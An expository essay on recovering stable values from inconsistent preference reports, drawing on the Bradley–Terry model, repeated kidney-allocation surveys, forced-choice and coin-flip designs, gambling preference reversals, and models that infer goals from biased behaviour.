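# Recovering stable values from inconsistent preference reports by asking clarifying questions

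## Preferences, values and the ways reports of them conflict

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or watching what they choose. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with surveys and laboratory choices. More recently, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, to ask questions in ordinary words and base each new question on the previous answer. But people still describe what they want vaguely, and their descriptions often conflict with each other and with what they later choose.

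A renter tells a letting agency's chatbot that quiet matters most to her. The chatbot shows her two flats at the same rent, one on a quiet street forty minutes from her office and one above a busy road ten minutes' walk from it. She picks the loud one. The chatbot has to decide what to show her next, but her choice conflicts with her stated priority.

The remark and the pick are both preference reports, meaning anything a person says or chooses that someone takes as evidence of what they want. The pick expresses a preference, which ranks one particular option above another, while the remark expresses a value, which is a consideration she treats as mattering across many choices. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, borrow a narrower definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which values are criteria for choosing that are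 "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with a close friend wants it to be open and intimate, but only the intimacy counts as a value. The renter's wish for quiet may or may not be a value in this sense. If she wants quiet only so that she can sleep, it is instrumental, and a bedroom at the back of a loud building might do just as well.

Developers of language models often conflate preferences with values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for assuming that such choices reveal values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out.

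Utility is a number assigned to each option so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher number. For such numbers to exist, her preferences must be complete (for any two flats, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, adds that the ranking must not depend on how someone describes the options or asks about them. A preference or value is stable if the person would report it again when nothing relevant has changed. Relevant changes include a new job across town, but not a different order of listings on a screen. Noise is variation in her answers that reflects no difference in what she wants.

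### Six sources of conflict

The renter's two reports could have come apart for at least six reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source | What happened to the renter | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or a mood | She tapped the wrong listing, or had just got off a delayed train | Repeat the question another day |
| Ambiguous wording | By "quiet" she meant the neighbours, not the traffic | Reword the question |
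| An unstated condition | She needs quiet only when she works from home | Ask when the preference applies |
| The form of the question | Something else on the page made the loud flat look like a bargain | Ask in another format |
| A change of mind | She visited both flats and found that the noise bothered her less than she expected | Update: drop the older report |
| Competing values | She wants calm at home and she wants her evenings back | Ask about the trade-off |

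Repeating a question helps correct slips, which tend to cancel out, but it works less well on people who had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call these people's answers non-attitudes, after survey research from the 1960s in which many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful prompts, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Purely random errors would mostly have averaged out. But inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the rest, and removing them removes those views.

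Repeating a question may not reveal that it has been misunderstood. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters scoring how "helpful" answers are. One rater takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can score consistently from week to week while judging a different quality from the others. Consistent answers from the renter therefore don't prove that the chatbot has understood her. It would do better to ask what she would hear in a flat she called quiet.

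An unstated condition is easy to confuse with a change of mind because the person's answer changes in both cases, but only a change of mind makes the earlier answer out of date. If she has changed her mind, the chatbot should stop using her remark about quiet. If she wants quiet on the days she works from home, the remark and the pick both still reflect what she wants, and a chatbot that keeps only the latest one will serve her badly as soon as her job goes remote.

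The effects of a question's form are the best documented of the six. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) described two flats to about 400 people. Flat A was small and five minutes from work, and flat B was larger and fifteen minutes away. Some participants also saw a third flat, slightly larger than B but thirty-five minutes away, which almost nobody wanted. Among participants asked to choose a flat, the share preferring B to A was 51% without the third flat and 79% with it. Other participants gave the highest rent they would pay for each flat, and about 80% of them named a higher rent for B whether or not they saw the third flat.

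Lee and colleagues suggest that answers to the rent question are steadier because a question about money makes people think of what similar flats cost. For a further 400 or so people, they replaced size with distance to a supermarket, which has little bearing on rent. There the third flat shifted the rent answers about as much as the choices (from 47% to 61%, though that shift just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance). A steady answer may therefore reflect market prices rather than what the person values. Asking in a second format can show that the format matters, but not which of the two answers to believe.

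The range of options also affects the preferences people report. In *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, people chose between or rated flats that differed in rent and distance from a campus. Some saw lists in which the rents varied widely, and others saw lists in which the distances did. Of the 25 flats common to every condition, the most expensive and closest one ranked anywhere from the 28th to the 80th percentile, depending on the condition. A statement like "quiet matters most" also assumes a range of options. The renter may have been thinking of a choice between a silent flat and a slightly less silent one, with commutes that hardly differed.

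Competing values are the only source of conflict in which there is nothing to clarify. She wants both a short journey and a quiet bedroom, and no available flat has both, so the useful question is how many extra minutes of travel she would accept for a quiet bedroom. She may have no answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both, and that a single utility number hides this. Philosophers test for this by making one option slightly better, for example by taking £20 off the rent of the loud flat. The discount settles the choice if she was indifferent between the flats, but not if she was torn.

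### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods that learn preferences from choices need some rule for turning inconsistent answers into utilities. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing option A over option B depends on the gap between their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the two flats have equal utility, the renter picks each half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of the quiet flat means she picks it 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The same formula can be run backwards to estimate the gap from her choices. If she picks the quiet flat three times out of four, the best estimate is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Adding 10 to the utility of both flats doesn't change how often she picks each one, because that depends only on the gap.

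The formula is a special case of a rule called Boltzmann rationality. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and as β rises the better option becomes nearly certain. With two options and β set to 1, the rule gives Bradley–Terry. Choices alone reveal only β multiplied by the utility gap, so a careless renter with a strong preference and a careful renter with a weak one can leave identical records. The same choices also fit a negative β with every utility reversed, which describes a person who reliably picks what she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule this out, so anyone fitting the model has to assume that people mostly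 choose what they want.

The model also assumes that mistakes are more common the closer two options are in utility. Each answer is assumed to be independent of earlier ones, and only the utilities push answers in either direction. In the version for three or more options, adding another flat to the page cannot change the odds between the first two. The experiment by Lee and colleagues contradicts that last assumption. Under the formula, a 51% share for flat B implies a utility gap of 0.04 and a 79% share implies a gap of 1.3, although neither flat had changed. These are shares of different people, not one person's repeated choices, but developers who pool many people's comparisons to train a model would also be treating the shift as a change in utility.

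The model properly describes only two of the six sources, slips and moods. It counts the others as noise or, worse, as part of the utilities. Ghafouri and colleagues partly defend the model. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, they think it is reasonable to call this a weak preference for A. But they object that the order of the options on the screen could produce the same 75%, and the formula would treat both cases the same way.

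### Whether questions discover preferences or construct them

There may not have been a preference between the two flats before anyone asked. In an old joke that Tversky and Thaler had applied to this problem, one baseball umpire calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third umpire, and holds that a constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering rather than reads from a "master list". He thinks this happens especially with important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and gives homes as an example. The standard evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

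*Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) contrasts the view that questions neutrally measure existing opinions with the view that they help shape them. When people do not know what they want, a question can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or draw out a view more definite than any they hold. If a chatbot asks the renter to rate the importance of quiet from 1 to 10, she will give a number even if she had none in mind.

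The economist Charles Plott defended the opposite view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes the hypothesis as saying that people have coherent preferences that their early choices may not show, because unfamiliar tasks produce biased answers. With enough practice and enough at stake, people come to make considered choices that reflect those preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that this takes rational choice for granted and asks psychology to explain only the exceptions, as if a science of vision studied only illusions. Sugden and his collaborators tested the hypothesis in experiments with repeated, paid practice and often found that the anomalies persisted. Slovic acknowledges that two sets of experiments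 did eliminate preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's view looks strongest under conditions like those, which are very different from the conditions facing a person who looks for a flat every few years.

An intermediate view is possible. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people both choose between flats and rate them, and found that the rankings reversed between the two tasks. They could explain the reversals with constant underlying utilities by supposing that the task changes how people weight or combine the features. In their account, the feature that someone judges more important counts for more in choosing than in rating. If anything, this makes the renter's case more puzzling, since choosing should have favoured quiet.

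"Recovering" what the renter wants means something different on each view. If her preferences already exist, recovering them means estimating a right answer. Good questions improve the estimate, and her considered choices later on can show how close it came. If she constructs her preferences, there may be no earlier answer to find. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, as quoted by Slovic, argues that survey designers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists". Her answer is then judged by whether she reached it through a process she can follow and defend. In *Eliciting Environmental Values*, Fischhoff (1997) adopted a version of this standard for a project on public attitudes to the environment, which aimed to help people give the best answers they could and to report how definitive those answers were.

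A person's values may be stable even if their preferences are not. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, although "labile" means that the values can shift too. The renter may have cared about quiet for years, even if she had no view on these two flats until she saw them. If so, a chatbot could try to recover that value.

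In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested the more modest standard of showing people their conflicting answers and letting them say which is truer to themselves. People can sometimes do this. For example, when asked whether they would buy another ticket after losing one, and then whether they would buy one after losing the same sum in cash, they often switched from no to yes. Those who heard the questions in the other order said yes to both. This was an informal observation, and Kahneman added that other problems leave people dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that there is a true self to consult, and suspects that people's judgments about which answer is truer would also vary with context.

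### The cost of asking

No renter would put up with a chatbot that worked through all six responses every time two reports disagreed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) define a good method as one that keeps down a weighted sum of two quantities, the time and mental effort the person spends and the disagreement between the system's choices and the person's own. They give the example of a reader who says they like articles about tennis. A short question is worth asking here because it would show whether the reader follows the professional circuit or wants a better serve.

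Clarification is harder in the renter's case. The chatbot has to wait a day before repeating a question. A question about trade-offs makes her compare minutes with decibels, and if she is tired she may give whatever answer ends the conversation, which adds noise to the record the chatbot is trying to clean up. If the construction view is even partly right, a clumsy question can also leave her with a firmer opinion than she had reason to form, without anyone noticing at the time. It is therefore important to consider whether the answer would change anything. If someone else took the quiet flat this morning and there are no others like it, the chatbot doesn't need to know today why she passed it over.

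## Asking the same people the same moral question ten times: kidney allocation

The simplest way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask about it again. Researchers who survey moral judgments for use in AI systems usually ask only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same questions to members of the public in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each question, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Other researchers have used answers like these to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchanges.

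### What participants saw

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Every session contained 60 pairs of patients. In Study One, each patient's profile listed the decades of life they stood to gain, number of child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and past serious crimes. In Study Two, it listed the years of life they stood to gain, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant and level of obesity.

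Most pairs of patients had random combinations of these features, but six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They intended three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair from Study Two, patient A would gain 25 years, had two elderly dependents and was of normal weight, while patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and was overweight. But B had waited seven years, compared with five for A, and could work 30 hours a week, compared with 10 for A. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

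Many people dropped out. Only 17 participants in Study One and 29 in Study Two answered all 600 questions, so the researchers analysed the 19 and 52 people who had answered at least 300. Both samples are small, and people who keep coming back to a survey may be more careful than those who don't.

For each person and each repeated pair, stability is the share of showings in which the person chose the patient they picked more often overall. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over twenty showings, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

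### How often answers changed

On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in Study Two, they did so 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time on average. Only one of the hard pairs in Study One really divided people, and the figure for that pair was 89.7%. In their abstract, Boerstler and colleagues say that answers to controversial pairs changed around 10–18% of the time, though the averages in their tables imply 10–14%.

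People varied a lot around those averages. For each hard pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. If people were picking the wrong patient by accident, they should have done so about as often on the easy pairs, where reversals were very rare. In Study Two, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They took longer to give their less frequent answer to a hard pair, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. The number of features to compare doesn't explain much either, since answers were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed on all five.

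How similarly a participant valued the two patients was a better predictor of stability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. They then added up the weighted features for each patient and took the gap between the totals. On the hard pairs, a smaller gap went with less stable answers (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). They describe a small gap as difficulty, but they inferred that difficulty from choices and did not ask anyone how hard a decision felt.

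The inference is also partly circular. The answers to the repeated pairs helped set the weights, so a person who alternated on a pair would tend to get weights that made it look close. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this in a larger follow-up by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three of five sessions. Closer pairs again had less stable answers, and people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average.

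### Models fitted to different sessions

The six repeated pairs are a small part of the data. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then had each model predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73–75% for models of different people. The researchers took this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, and were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

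But 60 answers are too few to identify anyone's rule. The researchers showed this by training models on answers generated from a fixed rule, such as "longest wait first, then more dependents". Models from different simulated sessions still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore appear even if the person followed a fixed rule consistently. The remaining 7 to 9 percentage points could come from a changing rule, or from a constant rule that the person applies inconsistently when two patients have similar priority.

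The comparison between people has a problem too. The researchers trained each model for this comparison on all of a person's sessions, and models trained on more answers are less erratic. This probably makes different people look more alike than they would if each model were trained on one session.

### What follows from 86% stability

Consider a person who gives their usual answer to a hard pair 86% of the time, about the average in Study Two, and suppose that each answer is independent of the others. Then:

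- The best possible prediction of a single answer is right 86% of the time.
- Two sessions agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time.
- The majority of three answers matches the usual one 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 95% of the time.

A model can't predict more than 86% of answers to the hard pairs unless it has information about the occasion, such as whether the person was tired. Without that information, the best it can do is predict the person's usual answer every time. Over all pairs, many of them easier, Boerstler and colleagues' models predicted 89–91% of a typical person's choices.

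The majority calculation makes repeating questions about hard pairs look worthwhile. A single answer to a hard pair misrepresents the person's usual view 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the majority of three answers and 2% for the majority of five. Easy pairs don't need repeating, but hard pairs are also the ones a system most needs to ask about. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, answers to close pairs reveal the most about where a person's choice tips from one patient to the other, but they are also the least reliable.

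Independence can easily fail. A participant who remembers choosing A last time may choose A again for that reason alone, which makes the preference look firmer than it is. A mood that lasts a whole session may push all three answers the same way. Their majority is then right 86% of the time, no better than a single answer, so it is safer to spread the repeats over several days. Someone who picks A in six sessions and then B in the last four may have changed their mind, and the majority answer would then be the one they have abandoned.

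Averaging stability across people can overstate how often a majority of their repeated answers is right, even when each person's answers are independent. Suppose half the participants are 100% stable on a pair and the other half are 72% stable. The average is still 86%, but a majority of three answers from the same person is right only about 90% of the time, less often than if everyone were 86% stable. For someone who is 60% stable, the majority is right 65% of the time, so repetition helps little when a person's answers are most in doubt.

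### Judging a model by the person's own consistency

When people answer the same question differently at different times, it is unfair to expect a model to predict their answers perfectly. Several research groups now ask participants the same questions twice and use how consistently they answer as a benchmark for the model. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, then had it predict that person's other answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model matched 72.8% of the answers, while participants who took the survey again two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own.

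Dividing one figure by the other gives 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer to each question already scores 59.3%, or 75% of the benchmark. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. They did worse on economic games played for real money, where the interviews and surveys brought no improvement over a short demographic description.

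People's agreement with themselves is also lower than the limit on how well a model can predict their answers. The person in the calculation above agrees with themselves 76% of the time, but a model that always predicted their usual answer would match them 86% of the time. Comparing two sessions counts the variation in both, while comparing a model with one session counts it only once. Many of the survey questions have more than two possible answers, so these exact numbers don't apply to them, but the limit is still higher than self-agreement. A simulation that reached 79.5% could therefore still become more accurate.

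The benchmark also depends on the scoring rule. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, reports an average retest accuracy of 81.7%. It gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions, so a guess in the middle of the scale always scores at least half. Models built from the dataset reach 71.7%, or about 88% of the benchmark. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) objects that such scores show how well a model predicts answers, but not how many questions to real people it could replace.

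An average also doesn't show whose answers the model predicts poorly. In the follow-up kidney study, Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how stable their answers were and how well the models from their different sessions agreed. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict the answers of someone who often reverses them.

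Giving the same answer to a repeated question is also the easiest kind of consistency to achieve. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), people answered pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in two forms, and their answers matched on only 33% of the pairs.

### What pairwise choices leave out

None of these figures shows why a person chose one patient over another. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and had them explain their choices aloud. Each participant saw two pairs of patients adapted from Boerstler and colleagues' study, and a third pair built from features that participant had said were important.

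Many participants weighed features in ways that don't fit the usual models. A standard Bradley–Terry model gives each additional dependent the same weight, but one participant cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not whether there was one child or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others, told by the interviewers that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, considered time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar transformations. A feature's importance could also depend on the rest of the profile, as when a patient's children counted only if they were young.

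Participants with different values could also make the same choice. Some marked down heavy drinkers because they thought these patients might not look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patients responsible for their illness. Both groups would prefer a patient who never drank, so their recorded choices would match. They would probably disagree about a former drinker who had completed treatment, but a system that had learned only from their choices could not predict that.

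The interviews also suggest why answers change. While explaining themselves, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One was drawn to how much a patient could work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to indicate quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. A person who makes different assumptions about the missing facts on different days may give different answers even though their values haven't changed. Their preference depends on those facts, and a question about them would reveal this.

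Each person was interviewed only once, so the interviews can't show whether those who wavered aloud would also have changed their answers in a later session. Asking people for reasons can also change their answers, so the four who changed their opinion might not have done so if they had only clicked on a patient.

### What a forced choice hides

Boerstler and colleagues made participants choose a patient every time. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked two groups 15 kidney allocation questions. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

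Many people who would rather flip a coin than decide apparently still lean towards one patient. In the group that had to choose, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. In the group that could choose a coin flip, the popular patient's share was 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if coin flips are excluded. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the popular patient under a forced choice, compared with 50% if those people had chosen at random. A forced choice records which patient they lean towards but not their reluctance to decide.

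McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons why people may be reluctant to choose. The patients may seem too similar, both may seem deserving, each may be better in some respect, or the person may not want to "play god". The researchers turned several of these reasons into formulas. In the simplest, the coin has a fixed score, each patient's score is their advantage in utility over the other, and the chance of each response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the coin's score is 1, the person flips 58% of the time between equal patients and 27% of the time when the utility gap is 2. Other formulas give the coin a higher score when both patients have high utility, or when neither is better on every feature. A clarifying question about trade-offs would help someone who is torn between two features, but would only annoy someone who finds the patients equally deserving.

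Language models rarely show this reluctance unless someone trains them to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on kidney questions. The models almost always agreed with people on Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, but often went against the majority on the hard ones. They seldom chose the coin, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. These models flipped coins roughly as often as people did, but more than 60% of their flips came where the human had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the human had flipped. A developer who used such a model to stand in for a person would often be wrong about which questions left that person undecided.

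### Noise, indecision or change

People who change their answer about who should get a kidney may have made a slip, been influenced by a mood, been undecided or changed their mind. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern in repeated answers.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | As many reversals on easy pairs as on hard ones | Reversals on easy pairs were very rare |
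| Moods | Answers agree within a session more than between sessions | Study Two repeated pairs within sessions, but its stability scores pool both kinds of repeat |
| Indecision | Reversals on close pairs, slow answers, frequent use of a coin option | The first two fit; the coin option comes from a separate study |
| Change of mind | A switch that lasts | Some signs among the least stable people |

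Indecision best explains most of the evidence. An undecided person may still have stable values, because someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick either without contradicting themselves. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but add that the patients themselves care which of them is chosen. If a person's view is evenly balanced, a hospital should know that before it treats one of their answers as decisive.

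There is also some evidence of real change. In the follow-up study, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the model's errors on the 153 people who were unstable on both measures grew as more questions passed. Independent noise would have kept the error rate constant. They also report large shifts in this group's feature weights, but this is weaker evidence because their measure adds up the changes from session to session. It can only rise, and random answers would raise it too.

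Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same choices. Participants with more stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been working out what they thought, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers would be the better guide.

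To tell these apart, researchers would need several kinds of data from the same people. They could repeat hard pairs within a session and again weeks later, offer a coin flip as an option on some pairs, and ask for reasons after a reversal. They would also need a comparison group that is never asked to explain its answers, since explaining an answer can change it.

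## Preference reversals, and whether people correct their own contradictions

In the kidney studies, people mostly contradicted themselves on close calls, and asking again often showed which way they leaned. In other cases, people give one answer to one form of a question and a conflicting answer to another form, however many times researchers ask. The best-known example is the preference reversal between choosing bets and pricing them.

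### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet (P for probability): a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The P bet pays an average of $3.95 per play, and the $ bet pays $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it.

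If the students had based both answers on the same utilities, they would have put the higher price on the bet they chose to play. They chose the P bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the $ bet. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings averaged about 3 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

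Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so other features count for more. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet above the P bet, but the ratio had no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots. In their account, people give payoffs more weight when the answer is a sum of money.

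The bets in these two experiments were imaginary, so the students had little reason to think hard. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. To give them a reason to price honestly, a roulette wheel set a random offer for each bet. The student sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as their price, and otherwise played it. Someone who values a bet at 400 points but asks for 550 would turn down an offer of 500 and keep a bet worth less to them. Students who had chosen the P bet still priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time, while those who had chosen the $ bet priced the P bet higher 11% of the time.

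In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic again found reversals, this time among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Economists then tried to eliminate the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) varied the method, including whether participants had money at stake. The reversals persisted, and by Grether and Plott's measure real stakes made them more common, although later theorists have questioned that measure. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced the reversals in 1996.

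### Why averaging does not help

In the third experiment, each student made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released an interview with a student who had answered three times in this way. His P bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, and his $ bet an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the P bet at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550, an average of 567. Yet he chose the P bet all three times, so repetition made both of his conflicting answers look firmer.

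A stated price has three parts: what the bet is worth to the person, a bias from the form of the question, and noise. Averaging repeated prices reduces only the noise. In the first experiment, students' selling prices for the $ bets were $3.56 above the bets' average payout. Suppose someone values the $ bet at its average payout of $3.94, the form of the question adds $3.56, and the noise has a standard deviation of $2. A single price will usually fall between $3.50 and $11.50. The average of a hundred prices will usually fall within 40 cents of $7.50, which is still $3.56 more than the bet is worth to that person.

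Mixing the two kinds of question is no better. If a system treats the student's answers as six comparisons, each bet wins three, and a Bradley–Terry model scores them equally, as if he were indifferent. But he told the interviewer that he would take the P bet every time. Two more questions about price would have put the $ bet ahead, so the result depends on the researcher's mix of questions. The wording of the price question also matters. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the highest price people would pay for a bet, instead of the lowest they would accept, the overpricing of $ bets disappeared. The main reversal became less common (51% of cases in which people chose the P bet) and the opposite one more common (27%).

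### Modelling the errors

A system with an accurate model of how a question distorts people's answers could correct for the distortion, for example by subtracting $3.56 from every selling price for a $ bet. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) developed a general version of this idea in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random noise will predict the smoking well and infer that the person values smoking.

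Their model allows for two kinds of systematic error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days (counted as $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (counted as $3.23). They therefore plan to wait for the $110, but when day 30 arrives they take the $100.

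Evans and colleagues use a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she should have gone to the other shop, which was nearer. Discounting can explain her route. Suppose a doughnut gives her 6 units of pleasure at once and 4 of regret a step later, while the café gives her 2 units of pleasure at once and 3 more a step later. The café is better overall, by 5 to 2. When the doughnut is five steps away and the café seven, she values the doughnut at 0.43 and the café at 0.58, so she sets off for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, with the café two steps further on, she values the doughnut at 4 and the café at 1.42, so she goes in.

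The system works backwards from her route, calculating how likely each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error would be to produce it. It also accounts for whether she foresees her own weakness, since someone who does might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The result is a posterior, the probability of each explanation given her behaviour. In one example, a person visits a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, whereas a model without discounting infers that they prefer doughnuts.

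A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it depends on the system's initial assumption about the amount of random error. Evans and colleagues also showed routes like Alice's to 120 people, who rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the model's inferences roughly match those people make about each other, but not that either set is correct, because Alice is fictional and has no preferences to check them against. The model can detect only the biases that its designers thought to include.

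### One set of choices, many possible goals

Adding more biases to such a model makes it more realistic, but cannot by itself reveal what someone wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting actions. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

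Even then, every possible reward function fits. The proof takes one line: for any goals, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three specific pairings that always fit. Applied to the student who chose the P bet and put a higher price on the $ bet, they look like this:

| What he wants | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|
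| To choose the P bet and to price the $ bet higher (reward 1 for each, 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the highest reward | Chooses P, prices $ higher |
| To avoid doing exactly those things (reward −1 for each, 0 for anything else) | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Chooses P, prices $ higher |
| Nothing (reward 0 for everything) | Follows a fixed rule: choose P, price $ higher | Chooses P, prices $ higher |

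Two more sensible explanations also fit. He may value the P bet more but give the prize too much weight when he names a price, or he may value the $ bet more but become too cautious when he has to choose. We can't decide between any of these explanations by observing him further if each comes with a planner that matches what he would do in every situation.

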